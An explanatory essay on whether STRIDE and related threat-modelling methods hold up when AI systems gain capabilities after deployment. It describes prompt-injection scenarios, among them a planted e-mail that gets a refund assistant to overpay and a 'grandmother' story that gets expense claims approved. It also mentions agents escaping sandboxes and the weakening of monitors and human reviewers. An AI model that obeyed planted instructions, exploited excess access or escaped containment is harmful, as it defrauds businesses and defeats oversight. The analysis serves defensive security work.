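# Can STRIDE and Similar Threat-Modelling Methods Cope with Systems Whose Capabilities Change After Deployment?

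## How STRIDE works, and how a deployed system's capabilities can change

Threat modelling means working out how a system could be harmed or cause harm, and deciding what to do about each possibility, preferably before the system is built. STRIDE, one of the older methods, is an acronym for six types of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst draws a diagram of the system and considers which of the six could occur in each part. Two Microsoft employees wrote the list down in 1999. Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues (2018) surveyed twelve methods in *Threat Modeling*, for the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and judged STRIDE the most mature. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* still lists it as a common choice.

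Security teams now also use STRIDE on AI systems, including AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools over many steps towards a goal. These systems can gain new capabilities months after a team has analysed and released them, because somebody has connected a new tool or substituted a stronger model. Whether a method that begins with a drawing of the design can cope with this depends partly on how the drawing works and partly on the kind of change.

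### What a threat model is for

In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners define threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to bring out concerns about its security and privacy. The team works from a drawing or description, so its conclusions hold only as far as that representation matches the real system. The resulting threat model records what the system consists of, what could go wrong, and what the team does about it.

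The Threat Modeling Manifesto organises threat modelling around four questions. A team first asks "What are we working on?" and usually answers with a diagram. It then asks "What can go wrong?" and lists the threats. When it asks "What are we going to do about it?", it often decides to fix the problem, but it may also drop the risky feature, pass the risk to somebody else, or accept it. Finally, the team asks "Did we do a good enough job?" and reviews its own analysis.

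Adam Shostack, who was responsible for threat modelling at Microsoft in the late 2000s, developed these questions between 2006 and 2014. An early version of the first question, from the introduction to his textbook and preserved in Packt's *How To Use This Book*, was "What are you building?" Shostack (2024) explains in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that "building" invites a team to analyse the whole product, including finished parts. Changes to finished software are expensive, so the exercise can become an endless reopening of old decisions. He would rather have the team look at whatever it is changing now. This is good advice for ordinary software, but it gives a team no reason to re-examine a component that becomes more capable without anyone on the team editing it.

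He also prefers "a good job" to the Threat Modeling Manifesto's "a good enough job", partly because the plainer wording leaves room to judge the work over years, for instance by whether penetration tests and incident reports turn up fewer problems than they used to. He and the manifesto mostly agree about revising threat models. The manifesto ranks continuous refinement above a single delivery, so few practitioners today would defend a threat model that a team writes once and files away. However, the manifesto's cue for revisiting the analysis is a change in the design.

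### The 1999 memo and its six threats

STRIDE first appeared in a memo dated 1 April 1999 in *Interface*, an internal Microsoft journal. *20 Years of STRIDE*, published by Shostack + Associates, says the memo was the first to give structure to the search for threats, and that the public could not read it for more than a decade.

Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, recommended that every Microsoft product team use the design to look for threats during the design phase, and only then find and fix weaknesses in the implementation. In their terms, a threat is something harmful that could happen to a system, whether or not anyone intends it, such as an outsider reading a private file. A vulnerability is the flaw that makes the threat possible, such as a missing permission check on the file. An attack is what an intruder does to exploit the flaw. Their definition of a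 threat includes accidents, and they listed the corruption of data by faulty code under tampering.

Each of the six threat types violates a property that a secure system should have. *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach*, a 2006 article for software developers by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, pairs each type with its property.

| Threat | Property that fails | Meaning | Everyday example |
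|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Pretending to be someone or something else | A fake login page collects a customer's password |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data or code without authorisation | A shopper alters a hidden field in an online checkout form |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | A user deletes records, and no log shows who did it |
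| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Showing information to people who should not see it | An eavesdropper reads an unencrypted message on a network |
| Denial of service | Availability | Making a system unusable, if only for a while | Someone fills a shared disk so that nobody else can save a file |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining rights that one should not have | An ordinary user joins the administrators' group because the system never checks |

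The first three examples come from MDN's *Threat modeling frameworks and tools*, a guide for web developers, and the other three are based on cases in the memo. The types overlap, and one can lead to another. For example, someone who successfully poses as an administrator (spoofing) can shut the system down (denial of service). Hernan and colleagues advised analysts not to spend long tracing such consequences or arguing about which label fits.

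Kohnfelder and Garg did not apply all six threat types to every product. They judged that elevation of privilege did not apply to desktop applications such as Office, because the operating system separates privileged from unprivileged users. They added that an application could open a route to attacks on the operating system, and gave Office macros as an example. The exemption depends on the type of product, so it holds as long as the application remains that type.

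They also listed dangers that software alone could not fully address. One was privilege misuse, such as an administrator browsing an untrusted website while logged in with full rights. Another was a rogue administrator, and they admitted that Microsoft's products could do very little against one. They still wanted product teams to record in each review whether the team had dealt with such cases.

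In a 2022 interview with No Starch Press, Kohnfelder credited the list's long life to its simplicity, but said it was never presented as covering every threat. He said analysts need to consider other kinds of harm for robots and self-driving cars, which act directly on the world. He also said that redoing a design as the environment evolves is very hard, and gave this as a reason to build in more protection at the start.

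### The data flow diagram and STRIDE per element

STRIDE's six categories do not tell an engineer where in a system to look for threats. By 2008 Microsoft had settled on a fuller procedure, which Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* divides into four steps: diagramming, threat enumeration, mitigation and validation. These steps correspond to the four questions, which grew out of the same work.

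The team first draws a data flow diagram, which shows the system's processes, data stores, data flows and external entities. Microsoft's engineers added trust boundaries, dotted lines between parts that operate at different levels of privilege or trust, such as a company's server and a customer's browser. The team then uses STRIDE per element, a procedure that assigns each type of element a fixed subset of the six threats.

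| Element | What it stands for | Symbol | Threats to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | A program or computation that runs | Circle | All six |
| Data store | Data at rest, such as a file or database | Two parallel lines | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Data flow | Data in motion, for example over a network | One-way arrow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
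| External entity (or interactor) | A person or system outside the designer's control | Rectangle | Spoofing, repudiation |

Teams had previously brainstormed. Shostack thought that this might work for experts, though even they could not be sure of finding every threat or getting the same result twice. The instruction to "think like an attacker" had meant nothing to many ordinary engineers, who did not like to admit it. The pairings in the table gave them something to follow. Two Microsoft colleagues, Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard, had derived the pairings from an unpublished analysis of known security flaws, some from a public catalogue and some from the company's own response centre. Shostack wrote that the table reflected the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issued updates, and that another organisation might extend or replace it. He himself added a check for repudiation for data stores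 that serve as logs, since attackers delete logs to cover their tracks.

For mitigation, Microsoft's training put redesign first, followed by standard defences such as access control lists, home-made defences (with caution), and finally accepting the risk under company policy. Validation means checking that the final diagram matches the final code and that the team has considered every pairing and addressed each threat. Named individuals sign off that the trust boundaries are complete and that the model accurately describes what the team is building. Diagrams typically had 10 to 150 elements, and much of the comparison with the code was manual. Shostack listed automating this comparison as an open research problem.

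### A worked example: the Fabrikam sales database

Hernan and colleagues illustrated the procedure with an invented company, Fabrikam, which wants to collect accounting files from its sales force, compute sales figures on a server and produce weekly reports. The first diagram has two processes, two data stores and three data flows on the server side, and a trust boundary between the server and the salespeople's computers. The pairings above give twelve threats to consider for the processes, six for the stores and nine for the flows, a total of 27, not counting any for the salespeople.

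The drawing mistakenly shows data going into the analysis database with nobody reading it. A database without readers is a sign that the drawing leaves out part of the system, and data may leak from that part. The readers belong in the drawing even though the customer had not mentioned any and a designer might call them out of scope. The improved version also merges collection and analysis into one process. It shows everything on the salespeople's side as external entities, because an attacker there need not use Fabrikam's software or follow its protocols.

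The analyst then considers each element in turn. Someone could read or alter the sales data as it crosses the Internet, or block the collection server on the last day of the quarter. An attacker who tampers with the list of sales systems could add his own and submit false figures. Someone could also pose as the collection process and gather everything the sales force sends in. A salesperson could overwrite old figures and deny having done so.

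One data flow, from the analysis process to its database, lies wholly inside the trust boundary. A strict theorist would skip it because the boundary marks off what the team trusts, while a practitioner would answer that anything can fail. Hernan and colleagues sympathized with both views and recommended examining the exposed flow from the salespeople first, then this one as well. The database may be on another machine, or the company may not have decided where to put it. They added that even a reliable boundary is no reason to relax, because "situations change".

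During the walk, the analysts missed replay, in which someone sends a valid message a second time. They thought of it only when they turned to a prepared list of questions about tampering with data flows. A salesperson competing for a trip to Hawaii could submit the same sales twice. Tampering was already listed as a threat to that flow, but the analysts hadn't thought of the form it could take there, and no table of pairings could have shown them.

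Hernan and colleagues called the method's results inside Microsoft promising and said it had turned up a design issue in nearly every case, though they gave no figures. They also conceded that nobody could prove that components which are each immune to a threat remain immune in combination. In their experience, threats often appeared only when someone joined systems.

They also did not regard STRIDE as the only right way to model threats. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes a tree that starts from an attacker's goal, such as opening a safe, and branches into the ways of reaching it. PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, starts from business objectives. LINDDUN, a method for privacy, starts from a data flow diagram as STRIDE does, but the analyst checks the diagram for seven types of privacy threat, including linking records and identifying people.

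### Structural change and competence change

Suppose that some years later Fabrikam replaces its analysis process with an AI agent. The agent reads the sales files, queries the database and writes the weekly report. The security team redraws the diagram, considers all six threats to the agent's circle, signs off and releases the system. After that, the agent's abilities can grow in two ways that look quite different on the diagram.

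A structural change is a change after deployment that alters the diagram. Fabrikam might give the agent a new tool that sends the report by e-mail. That adds a data flow and an external entity, which bring five more threats to consider. It might also give the agent a memory to keep notes from week to week. The memory is a data store with one arrow in and one arrow out, which together add nine more threats. A new data source, such as the inbox for customer complaints, brings text from strangers across a trust boundary. This creates a risk of prompt injection, in which a language model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. New permissions are also structural changes, although they are easier to overlook. If the agent could only read the sales records and may now correct them, the diagram needs a second arrow, from the agent to the records. Wider rights on the server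 may move a trust boundary without adding any arrow.

Hernan and colleagues came close to this idea in their 2006 article when they observed that combining subsystems usually violates assumptions their designers made. Their example was a system that wasn't designed for the Internet but is later connected to it. STRIDE gives the team a clear way to handle such a change if someone updates the diagram. The team then adds rows of threats for the new elements, as it would for any others.

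A competence change lets a component do more without changing the diagram. Suppose a missing check has always left Fabrikam's salary records open to a sufficiently odd database query. The first agent wrote only simple queries, so it never exposed the records. Its successor has the same access, but when asked to explain a dip in one region's sales, it works out the odd query unaided and puts everyone's salary in the weekly report. Information disclosure was listed from the start as a threat for the arrow from the database to the agent, and the analysts may well have considered it, but only for the queries they expected. Checking the diagram against the code, as Shostack described, could catch a tool that somebody forgot to draw, but it would not catch this problem because the diagram still matches the code.

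The most familiar source of competence change is a new checkpoint, which is a saved version of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A supplier can move a product to a new checkpoint without changing the product's name, so a company that rents its model over the Internet may end up with a different model without changing its own software. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrower set of examples, also changes the weights. The operator usually fine-tunes a model for a purpose, but the model may also get better at things the operator didn't intend.

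A system's capabilities can also change while the model's weights stay the same. The model runs inside a scaffold, or harness, which is the software that supplies prompts, memory, tools and repeated attempts. If engineers rewrite the prompts so that the agent plans before it acts, or let it try again after a failure, it may complete tasks it used to fail. Using more computation per task can have a similar effect, as when the operator lets the model reason for longer, or runs it several times on one problem and keeps the best answer.

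Abilities discovered after deployment differ from the other cases because the system itself has not changed. A user finds a prompt that brings out something the model could do from the beginning. Strictly speaking, the threat model was already wrong at sign-off and has not gone out of date. This makes little difference to the team, because either way its signed analysis understates what one of the components can do.

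The line between structural and competence changes is not always sharp. A scaffold update that adds a memory is structural, while one that only rewords prompts is a competence change, and a single release may well contain both. Whether a structural change is visible also depends on how detailed the team's diagram is. Hernan and colleagues suggested merging similar elements within a trust boundary to keep the diagram readable. A team that takes this to its limit might draw the model, its scaffold and its memory as one circle. If a second memory were then added inside that circle, the diagram would stay the same and the team would miss the structural change.

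Practitioners disagree about how far STRIDE assumes that a system's capabilities are fixed. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* associates older forms of threat modelling with deterministic software that has relatively stable failure modes.

### When the attacker improves instead

Outside attackers also get better, which is separate from either kind of change in the system. In his work on attack trees, Schneier gave each branch a value, such as the cost of that step, and pointed out that the values mean little without knowledge of the attackers, who differ in skill, access, money and appetite for risk. In his example of a safe, the cheapest attack without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, at $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that the bribe rises to $80,000, the cheapest attack becomes a different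 one, at $60,000. Schneier noted that the values also change over time as attacks become easier. If burglars find a cheaper way to cut steel, an unchanged safe becomes less secure.

A plain STRIDE analysis contains no such values. Shostack treated attacker-centred modelling as a separate approach, and thought it hard to estimate attackers' resources and capabilities for widely sold software because different customers face different enemies. A STRIDE table therefore stays the same when attackers become more skilled, much as it does after a competence change. The two changes still call for different responses. If a rival firm acquires a better AI model for breaking into servers, the change lies outside Fabrikam's trust boundary, and Fabrikam can only strengthen its defences. If Fabrikam's own agent has become too capable for the access it has, Fabrikam can remove that access or return to the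 earlier checkpoint, if the supplier still offers it.

Prompt injection complicates the separation. If an outsider plants instructions in the complaints inbox and the agent follows them, the outsider gets the use of the agent's competence as well as its permissions. An upgrade that Fabrikam made to improve its weekly reports then also increases what the outsider can achieve with a successful injection, even if the outsider has learnt nothing new.

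## Where STRIDE assumes that capabilities are fixed

The diagram and threat list in a STRIDE analysis contain almost nothing about how capable each component is. Yet analysts rely heavily on assumptions about capability when they decide which threats matter most and which defences are good enough, and they seldom write those assumptions down.

### A support assistant with 37 threats to consider

Suppose a shop runs an AI assistant that answers customers' questions and requests refunds. The diagram has two external entities: the customers, and outside senders whose e-mails reach the support inbox. There are two processes, the assistant and a refund service, which is an ordinary program that checks refund requests and pays them. The only data store is the order database. Six data flows connect these parts:

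- questions from the customer to the assistant
- answers from the assistant to the customer
- e-mails from outside senders to the assistant
- order records from the database to the assistant
- refund requests from the assistant to the refund service
- records of paid refunds from the refund service to the database

Under STRIDE per element, the team has 37 cells to consider, each of which is one threat type applied to one element. The external entities account for 4 cells, the processes for 12, the store for 3 and the flows for 18.

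If the shop gives the assistant a tool that runs code, perhaps to calculate complicated partial refunds, the diagram gains a process and two flows, one for the code and one for the results. The process adds 6 cells and the flows add 3 each, which brings the total to 49.

If the shop keeps the same tools but moves the assistant to a stronger model, the assistant is still one circle with the same arrows, and the total stays at 37. Each circle stands for a process, which Shostack, describing Microsoft's practice in 2008, defined as "Code". It has a name and connections, but nowhere to record how well the code performs. This hardly matters for an ordinary program, because somebody has to edit the program before it can do anything new, and that person can also reopen the threat model. But a language model can do things that nobody wrote into it, and the next checkpoint may do more of them.

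The table of pairings handles this better than the diagram does. It already assigns all six threat types to every process, so a stronger model cannot introduce a type that the team never had to consider. However, as the replayed sales figures at Fabrikam showed, analysts still have to think of the form a threat could take, and for the assistant that depends on what they think it can do. Microsoft gave its engineers prepared trees of known attacks to help with this, and Hernan and colleagues expected people to extend the trees as new attacks were discovered. The trees help with attacks somebody has already seen elsewhere, but much less with something the shop's assistant became able to do last week.

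### Ratings that a stronger model overturns

*Improving Web Application Security* (Meier, Mackman and colleagues, 2003), a Microsoft guide, makes rating threats the last of six steps, because a team may not be able to afford to address them all. The team uses a scheme called DREAD to score each threat from 1 to 3 on five questions: how much damage it would do, how reliably an attacker could reproduce it, how easy it is to exploit, how many users it affects, and how easily somebody could discover the flaw. A total of 5 to 7 is low, 8 to 11 is medium and 12 to 15 is high. The team may decide to ignore low threats, depending on what it would cost to fix them.

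The exploitability rating depends directly on skill. A threat scores 3 if a novice programmer could carry out the attack quickly, 2 if it takes a skilled programmer, and 1 if it takes "an extremely skilled person" with in-depth knowledge every time. Reproducibility and discoverability also depend on what someone can do.

Here are three threats to the support assistant, with invented scores in the order of the acronym.

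| Cell | Threat | First model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering, refund service | Several partial refunds add up to more than the customer paid | 3+1+1+1+1 = 7, low | 3+3+3+1+2 = 12, high |
| Information disclosure, answers to the customer | A relative who shares the account learns of the customer's illness | 1+3+1+1+1 = 7, low | 2+3+3+1+1 = 10, medium |
| Spoofing, customer | A stranger with a crude story poses as a customer | 2+3+3+1+3 = 12, high | 2+2+2+1+3 = 10, medium |

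The first threat exists because the refund service checks each request against the price of the order but does not count earlier refunds. A fraudster who has bought something could plant instructions in an e-mail and get the assistant to claim several refunds for the same order. The first model loses track of tasks with many steps, so the fraudster would have to know the format of the requests and dictate each one. The analysts therefore score the threat as low and leave the flaw unfixed. The stronger model needs only an instruction to get this customer as much money as possible. It tries a few requests, checks the order records to see which went through, and finds the flaw by itself.

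In the second case, the first model only lists the products on the account, and the relative would need medical knowledge to draw any conclusion from them. The stronger model explains what people usually take them for. This raises the damage score as well as the exploitability score, so a more competent model can make a threat more harmful as well as more likely. The third rating becomes too high because the stronger model is harder to fool, and the team may keep spending money on a threat that has shrunk.

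All three threats sit in the original 37 cells.

Shostack objected to DREAD because it adds up numbers without defining their scales, which makes a judgement look like a calculation. The scores above could easily be a point higher or lower. DREAD is still taught, though, and *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026), a chapter of a university text, presents it as a complement to STRIDE. A team that drops the numbers still has to choose which threats to deal with first, and it rates a threat whenever it decides that "nobody would manage that".

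OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, scores the technical skill of likely attackers on a scale from 0 to 9 and advises teams to assume the worst-case group. This keeps teams from rating a risk too low when outsiders turn out to be more skilled than expected. It doesn't protect the shop in the example, because the assistant supplies the skill that the attack needs, and the fraudster may have no technical skills, which OWASP scores as 1.

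An "extremely skilled person" may also be a poor measure of difficulty by now. Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit vulnerabilities almost as well as the most skilled human researchers. In *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"*, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that AI has significantly increased the likelihood of new exploits and advises organisations to update their risk models. The same reasoning applies to a model that a company has installed in its own system as to one used by an attacker.

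STRIDE omits such estimates of skill partly by design. Microsoft's *The trouble with threat modeling* (2007) noted that some people ask "what's your threat model" when they mean "which attackers are you trying to stop?", and distinguished this from Microsoft's own use of the term. Shostack still holds a similar view. In *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he calls an AI-generated threat model that starts with assets and likely attackers "frankly, a bad threat model". A list of attackers would not have protected the shop either, because nobody would have listed the assistant as an attacker.

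### When the team stops

Analysts also rely on an idea of capability when they decide they have done enough. Hernan and colleagues told teams to repeat the process until they were "comfortable with any remaining threats". How comfortable a team is with a defence depends on how hard it seems to get around, which depends on who or what might try. According to an early account of the method in CODE Magazine, Microsoft did not consider a product's design complete until it had a threat model, which tied this judgement to an early stage of the work.

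Microsoft's process once had a step where a team could have recorded what it thought each component could do. In *How could LLMs change threat modeling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack recalls that the process had 17 steps when he arrived, and that the first was to list all assumptions. Nobody ever used the list. He cut the process to five steps and later to four. The cuts were reasonable for the software of the time, and an unused list gave no protection. But "the assistant cannot carry out a plan with more than two steps" would have belonged on it. Without such a list, only the person who rated the refund threat as low knows about that assumption.

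### Determinism and change over time

People who think that STRIDE cannot cope with AI usually point to the kind of software it was developed for. A Microsoft post from February 2026 ties older threat modelling to deterministic software and gives three reasons why AI systems break the old assumptions. A model can produce different outputs from the same input. It tends to comply with instructions, which makes prompt injection easier. Agents can also use tools, keep memories and start workflows by themselves, so one failure quickly leads to others. Microsoft also contrasts software that follows set rules with AI's "adaptive and evolving behavior", and says AI is less predictable because it learns from data.

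Similar claims are common. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that STRIDE assumes software is deterministic, whereas nobody can reliably reproduce a generative model's behaviour. *STRIDE-AI*, an adaptation of the method, begins with the same criticism of traditional methods. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI and the risks of unpredictable autonomy*, an interviewer asked Thomas Squeo of the consultancy Thoughtworks how to model threats when a system's behaviour can change over time. Squeo replied that the traditional approach often assumes "predictable, static behavior". Most of his answer was about unpredictable responses to new inputs, although he also recommended updating the threat model as the design evolves.

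These arguments conflate unpredictable behaviour with changing behaviour. Let *p*ᵥ(*y* | *x*) be the probability that version *v* of a model gives output *y* in response to input *x*. The model is nondeterministic if some input can produce more than one output. Its behaviour has changed between versions 1 and 2 if *p*₁ and *p*₂ differ. This is a competence change if version 2 can do something that version 1 could not, or does something more reliably.

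Random variation in an assistant's answers and changes to the system can each occur without the other. The shop might turn off its model's randomness, so that the same message always gets the same answer, and still replace the model with a stronger one next month. Another shop might run the same weights on its own computers for years and change nothing around them. Its assistant's answers would vary between conversations, but the range of likely answers would stay the same.

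If the assistant reveals another customer's address in one of every 10,000 test conversations, a shop with 20,000 conversations a day can expect about two leaks a day. Microsoft's advice suits this problem well. The company warns that something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a worldwide product, so it advises teams to set priorities by impact and use likelihood only to choose a response. Under this approach, staff can handle rare but severe failures, while frequent ones need automated controls.

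However, the figure of one in 10,000 applies only to the version the team tested. The next version might leak in one conversation in 100 (200 leaks a day) or never leak, and the shop can't predict which from the old tests. Prioritizing threats by impact helps somewhat, because the team no longer dismisses a threat for being unlikely, but it doesn't help when the impact itself grows, as it did with the customer's illness.

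The two problems also have different solutions. Switching off the randomness does not address the next upgrade, and staying on the old checkpoint postpones the upgrade but leaves the answers just as variable. A team that considers only nondeterminism may test thoroughly before release and still have no plan for a new model.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* comes closer to the question of capability. It argues that STRIDE works for conventional systems because their trust boundaries are relatively static, whereas in agent systems the language model's behaviour defines the boundaries at runtime. This argument has some merit. The line between the assistant and the refund service stays fixed in the diagram, but the protection it gives depends on which requests the model generates. However, even an unchanged model can generate different requests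 from one task to the next, so the argument alone does not show that a threat model will go out of date.

Microsoft also overstates its case when it says that traditional threat modelling assumes teams can mitigate risks completely. Its own older guidance let teams leave some risks in place. Shostack's list of options ended with accepting the risk, Meier and colleagues allowed teams to ignore low threats, and the 1999 memo said that it was often reasonable not to address denial of service. Teams have always accepted some risk, but the estimates of ability that made this risk look small have become less reliable.

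### Asking the questions again

Defenders of STRIDE reply that a threat model was always meant to be updated, so a team that gets a stronger AI model should simply ask the questions again. Meier and colleagues wrote in 2003 that applications are "rarely static" and that teams should repeat the exercise as their applications evolve.

Shostack gives the fullest version of this reply. In *Threat modeling as a dial, not a switch*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he says he is confused when people keep asking what should trigger threat modelling, because thinking about threats is part of every design decision. The depth can vary from a quick "what can go wrong?" for a minor feature to STRIDE per element for a critical one. On this view, moving to a stronger model is a design decision like any other, and the shop should consider the consequences before moving.

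*Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026), a Shostack + Friends Blog summary of a talk Shostack gave in August, extends the argument to AI in general. It claims that threat modelling is holding up better than any other security technique because the four questions apply to any kind of system. His colleague Adrienne Dandy agrees in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, but concedes that nobody can threat-model a large language model the way they would a traditional database.

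Shostack's white paper *PHANTOM-B* (2026) offers a separate list of threats for language models, but maintains that STRIDE still applies to the whole system and that data flow diagrams need no new symbols. Shostack describes a language model that processes expenses. An employee adds a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve claims that broke the rules, and if there are no other controls, the bill for a stay at the Ritz goes through. He comments that the possibilities are "only bounded by what the LLM can do". If that is right, the bound changes with every upgrade, and the existing diagrams have no place to record it.

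The reply is convincing as long as somebody decides to make the change. Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025) describes how a team can make this routine. Whenever developers propose a significant change to the design or implementation, a responsible person documents its security implications before anyone merges it. But if the supplier moves the shop to a new checkpoint, nobody at the shop has decided anything and there is no change to merge. The same is true when users discover abilities after release.

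There is a precedent for updating a threat model when the product hasn't changed. In a notice in *Threat Modeling Whitepapers and Advisories*, Shostack + Associates advises companies that rely on GPS for location or time to update their threat models because attacks have become more frequent and widespread, and the equipment for them cheaper. The companies' diagrams were still accurate, but an assumption about other people's abilities had failed. An operator of an AI system could likewise treat a new checkpoint as a reason to update its threat model, but someone would have to notice the change and work out which assumptions it affects.

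Repeating the analysis does not guarantee a new answer either. The shop's team would look at the same diagram and the same 37 cells, and would have last year's answers. Shostack listed reuse among Microsoft's reasons for documenting an analysis, and a team with an unchanged diagram would naturally reuse its old answers. To rate the refund threat correctly, the team has to know that the assistant can now carry out a plan with many steps. STRIDE has no step for finding this out, so they would have to test the model.

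The refund service resembles the joined systems whose assumptions fail in Hernan and colleagues' 2006 article, except that nobody has connected anything new to it. Its designers assumed that the assistant would send one sensible request for each complaint, and that assumption failed because the assistant, which was already connected, became more capable. The article's remark that situations change fits this case better, because it concerned a data flow inside the trust boundary, where the shop had also placed its assistant. Hernan and colleagues suggested extra layers of defence there.

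### Drawing the model as an untrusted outsider

Instead of tracking the model's ability, a team can also assume the worst from the start and draw the model as an external entity, outside the trust boundary, with possibly hostile aims and unlimited skill. Later changes in the model's ability then don't affect the analysis, because the team has already planned for a more capable model than any upgrade could produce.

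Hernan and colleagues did much the same with the salespeople's computers in their Fabrikam example. They also told designers to expect attackers to spend more time looking for flaws than the designers could imagine. Shostack defines an external entity as "Things outside your control", which arguably describes a rented model better than his definition of a process does. In the Help Net Security interview, Squeo recommends treating the agent as an untrusted component, giving it minimal privileges, checking each action separately, running it in isolation, and having a person approve high-impact decisions.

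If the team redraws the whole assistant as an external entity, the total falls from 37 cells to 33, because an external entity has two threats and a process has six. The four that disappear include tampering with the assistant and information disclosure by it, which are the most important for the team to check. A better drawing keeps the scaffold as a process, since the shop controls it, and puts only the model outside, with one flow for prompts and one for replies. The external entity adds 2 cells and the flows add 6, which brings the total to 45. Even then, the standard table omits "information disclosure by external entity", which Shostack mentioned in 2008 as something another organisation might add. A team that distrusts its own model needs to add it.

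This exercise leads to some good, inexpensive changes. The scaffold can fetch only the logged-in customer's records, so the model never has anyone else's address to reveal. The refund service can add up earlier refunds. It can also cap all refunds together at, say, £2,000 a day, which limits the loss to £6,000 if nobody notices a problem for three days. These measures work however clever the model is, as long as the shop has programmed them correctly and the model cannot alter them.

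However, the remedy makes ratings nearly useless. Against an opponent of unlimited skill, reproducibility, exploitability and discoverability all score 3, so every threat starts with nine points and the lowest possible total is 11. Only a threat that does the least damage and affects the fewest users is rated medium, and all others are rated high. The team can then prioritize threats only by damage and the number of people affected.

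Treating the assistant as a hostile writer of unlimited skill can also make it useless. The shop wants it to write to customers in the shop's name, and such a writer could make false promises or talk customers into handing over their passwords. To be consistent, the shop would have an employee check every answer and every refund, which would remove most of the reason for having an assistant. One of the unsolved engineering problems Dandy lists is how to build guardrails that scale without ruining the model's usefulness. Any team that deploys an agent has in practice decided to trust it to some extent.

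The remedy also fails because some of the usual mitigations work only up to a certain level of skill. Squeo, for example, suggests isolating the agent in a container, a sealed-off software environment, with rules about which services it can contact. A container may have flaws, so it is adequate only for a model that cannot find them, and AI agents have already escaped from environments that their operators thought were secure. A team that assumes unlimited skill therefore cannot rely on any container. If it decides that the container is good enough, it has assumed a limit to the model's skill after all, but is likely to record only that the agent runs in isolation.

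Human review has the same weakness. An employee who approves refunds sees the request and perhaps the assistant's reasons for it. She will catch a clumsy justification from the first model more easily than a fluent one from its successor. Asking for a fuller explanation may not help, since Shostack warns that a language model will make up a plausible account of what it did rather than an accurate one. He also lists over-reliance as a threat, because people accept a model's output to save time and effort. One of his students, for example, called a diagram drawn by a language model "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries, which the class had just discussed. People are more tempted to rely on a model in this way when its output is usually good.

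Businesses may not carry out the review at all. In *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack dismisses the advice to monitor and review a model's outputs regularly, saying businesses are "not going to fund" it. Squeo's alternative is to have a second model check the first one's outputs against company policy. That costs less, but whether it works depends on how the two models compare, and upgrading the first can make it more capable than the second.

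The worst-case assumption is therefore more useful for testing each defence than for describing the model. The daily ceiling on refunds passes this test, but the container and the approving employee fail it. For those two, the team would have to write down how capable a model it thinks each can withstand, and check again when the model changes.

### The rogue administrator

The rogue administrator in the 1999 memo is the closest classical case to an agent that outgrows its safeguards. Kohnfelder and Garg discussed him outside the six categories, under the heading "Beyond the basic threats". An administrator does not need to elevate his privileges because he already has what they call "godlike powers". The system's safety depends on him not using those powers for harm.

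The support assistant has far fewer rights, but part of its behaviour fits the same description. When a fraudster's e-mail leads it to overpay, the case still belongs under tampering, which the memo defines to include causing a trusted entity to modify data improperly. But suppose there is no fraudster, only an angry customer, and the stronger model, trying to satisfy him, discovers that it can keep sending refund requests. The assistant has then found a new use for its existing rights without gaining any, and no outsider has altered anything.

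Kohnfelder and Garg thought that administrators mostly did harm by accident. An assistant that reads strangers' e-mails while it has permission to request refunds is in much the same position as their administrator who browses the web with full rights. Their partial answer was two Windows 2000 features, Restricted Tokens and RunAs, which help people do ordinary work with fewer rights. The shop could likewise have the assistant read its mail without permission to request refunds, and grant that permission only for a particular order. Such measures limit the permissions of a person or program rather than their skill, so they stay useful when the skill increases.

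The comparison fails because administrators are restrained by more than the software. Kohnfelder and Garg relied on policies and procedures where the software could not help, and people generally follow these because they have jobs and reputations to lose. Shostack thinks it is a mistake to expect guilt or remorse from a language model. An administrator's abilities also grow slowly, and a company can interview a replacement before granting access. A new checkpoint normally receives all the old one's permissions on the day it is deployed.

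The memo also names something close to this. "Trust abuse" occurs when software from a trusted source (the memo's example is Microsoft itself) violates the user's privacy requirements, whether or not anyone intended it to. Kohnfelder and Garg had in mind code that sends a user's profile back to the vendor without permission. A checkpoint from a reputable supplier that starts disclosing customers' illnesses to their relatives would also qualify.

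## Measurements of how much AI systems change after release

The support assistant's stronger model and its scores were invented. Several organisations have measured how much real AI systems change, usually by repeating the same test with a new checkpoint, scaffold or successor model. The differences are often large, but some of the best-known figures combine the effects of two changes, or reflect a change in how a model answers rather than in what it can do.

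### A newer checkpoint under the same name

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to see whether an AI agent can carry out a long attack without help. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps per run, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

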